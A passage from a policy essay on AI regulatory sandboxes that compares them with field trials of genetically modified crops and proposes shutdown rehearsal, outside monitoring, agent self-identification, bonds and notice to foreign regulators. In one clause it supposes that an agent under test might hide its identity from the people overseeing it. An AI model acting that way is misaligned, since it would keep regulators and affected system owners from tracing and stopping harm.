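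A rehearsed shutdown limits how long a known harm continues. The firm should practise contacting patients and finding them doctors, or getting its cars off the road, before an emergency. For an agent, it should also practise cancelling unfinished tasks and notifying the owners of affected systems. Even with rehearsal, the firm cannot retrieve a copy of the system that someone else controls.

Monitoring outside the test boundary does not confine effects, but it shortens the time that harm goes unnoticed. American regulators did little such monitoring for genetically modified crops. GAO found that USDA lacked the resources to develop routine genetic tests for the land around trial sites and that developers reported most violations themselves. USDA's inspectors found noncompliance in only 2 to 4 per cent of the trials they checked. Yet USDA's records from January 2003 to August 2007 contained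 98 violations or potential violations that could have involved a release into the environment.

A US reform for genetically modified crops would also suit AI agents. After a modified maize approved only for animals was found in taco shells in 2000, the Environmental Protection Agency began requiring developers of pesticide-producing crops to supply a quick test for the modified gene. An AI authority could similarly require an agent under test to identify itself and give a contact at the firm. The owner of an outside system could then report a problem without first tracing its source. This would not help if the agent hid its identity, so the firm would also have to search its own records.

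Insurance or a bond limits how much of the cost falls on outsiders. Bayer could afford the $750 million rice settlement, but most start-ups could not pay that much. A bond is money that the firm deposits before the trial and recovers later if nobody makes a valid claim. Its size would be partly a guess, since nobody can predict how many outsiders an agent might harm. The authority could still set fixed payments for common losses, as the rice settlement did when it paid farmers by the acre, so that victims would not have to wait years for a court ruling.

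Notifying other jurisdictions of a trial leaves them better prepared if its effects reach them. When the EU asked its food safety authority, EFSA, about the genetically modified rice LLRICE601, EFSA had too little data for a full risk assessment. A short description of each AI trial, with a contact and a way to recognise the system, would give foreign regulators some information to work from. They still could not stop the trial, but notifying them would take little effort, and authorities could leave out trade secrets.

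### Whether a sandbox has to contain anything

Some people would confine trials to systems whose effects the operator can reverse. EU legislators partly adopted this position by making reversibility a condition of real-world tests, though not for vehicles. Greenpeace went further on rice, arguing that only a ban on trials and cultivation could prevent another contamination.

The principle would rule out tests of most medicines and all self-driving cars if it applied to every effect. WHO points out that refusing to test also does harm, because malaria keeps killing people in the meantime. A better condition is that somebody must be able to stop the system from spreading. A patient can accept a small risk of permanent injury for herself, but neither she nor the developer can accept the release of a dangerous model on everyone else's behalf. Prescription tools and robotaxis could enter a sandbox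 under this condition, but an open-weight release would have to wait until hosted tests were complete.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by technology and other companies, comes closest to the view that sandboxes are for learning and were never meant to contain an AI system's effects. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025) describes a sandbox as "a process of collaborative compliance" and wants regulators to choose projects that will teach them something, but it also expects a sandbox to protect fundamental rights. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* cites supporters, in general terms, who also value what regulators learn from watching AI systems in operation.

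CIPL is right that sandboxes are poor at containing effects. But a regulator that lets a firm test on the public has some responsibility for people who never agreed to take part, whatever it hopes to learn. The regulator also needs a boundary in order to learn, because it cannot measure a product's effects if it doesn't know who used it. CIPL recommends advice services or roundtables when a regulator does not need a live experiment. Those cheaper methods are usually the better choice if an authority can neither limit a test nor observe what happens outside it.

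Lawyers who advise companies warn that heavy conditions would drive firms away. In Hodge (2026), *AI and regulatory sandboxes*, Molly Su of King & Wood Mallesons says many firms already weigh the burden of preparing documents and talking to regulators against a limited return. Tina Herbing of Gorrissen Federspiel expects some to stay out to avoid close examination. Daniela Birnbauer of Schoenherr adds that large companies with good regulatory teams may not need a sandbox. The Regulatory Review reports that critics think liability could also deter developers.

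This is a serious objection to the EU's scheme, which offers firms little. Nobody knows how many firms extra conditions would deter, since only one EU country had a working sandbox in May 2026. The FCA could be strict because start-ups needed its licence, but an AI authority that demanded a large bond from every applicant might end up with no participants.

The conditions can vary with how much a system could harm people outside the test. A clinic testing a decision tool on 200 patients needs a list of those patients, a stop rule and ordinary insurance, most of which a careful clinic would have anyway. A firm testing an agent with open internet access should have to do much more, and if it withdraws as a result, the public loses little from the delay. If the extra conditions applied only inside a sandbox, the riskiest firms would have the most reason to test outside one. Legislators should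 therefore attach the conditions to the test, wherever it takes place.
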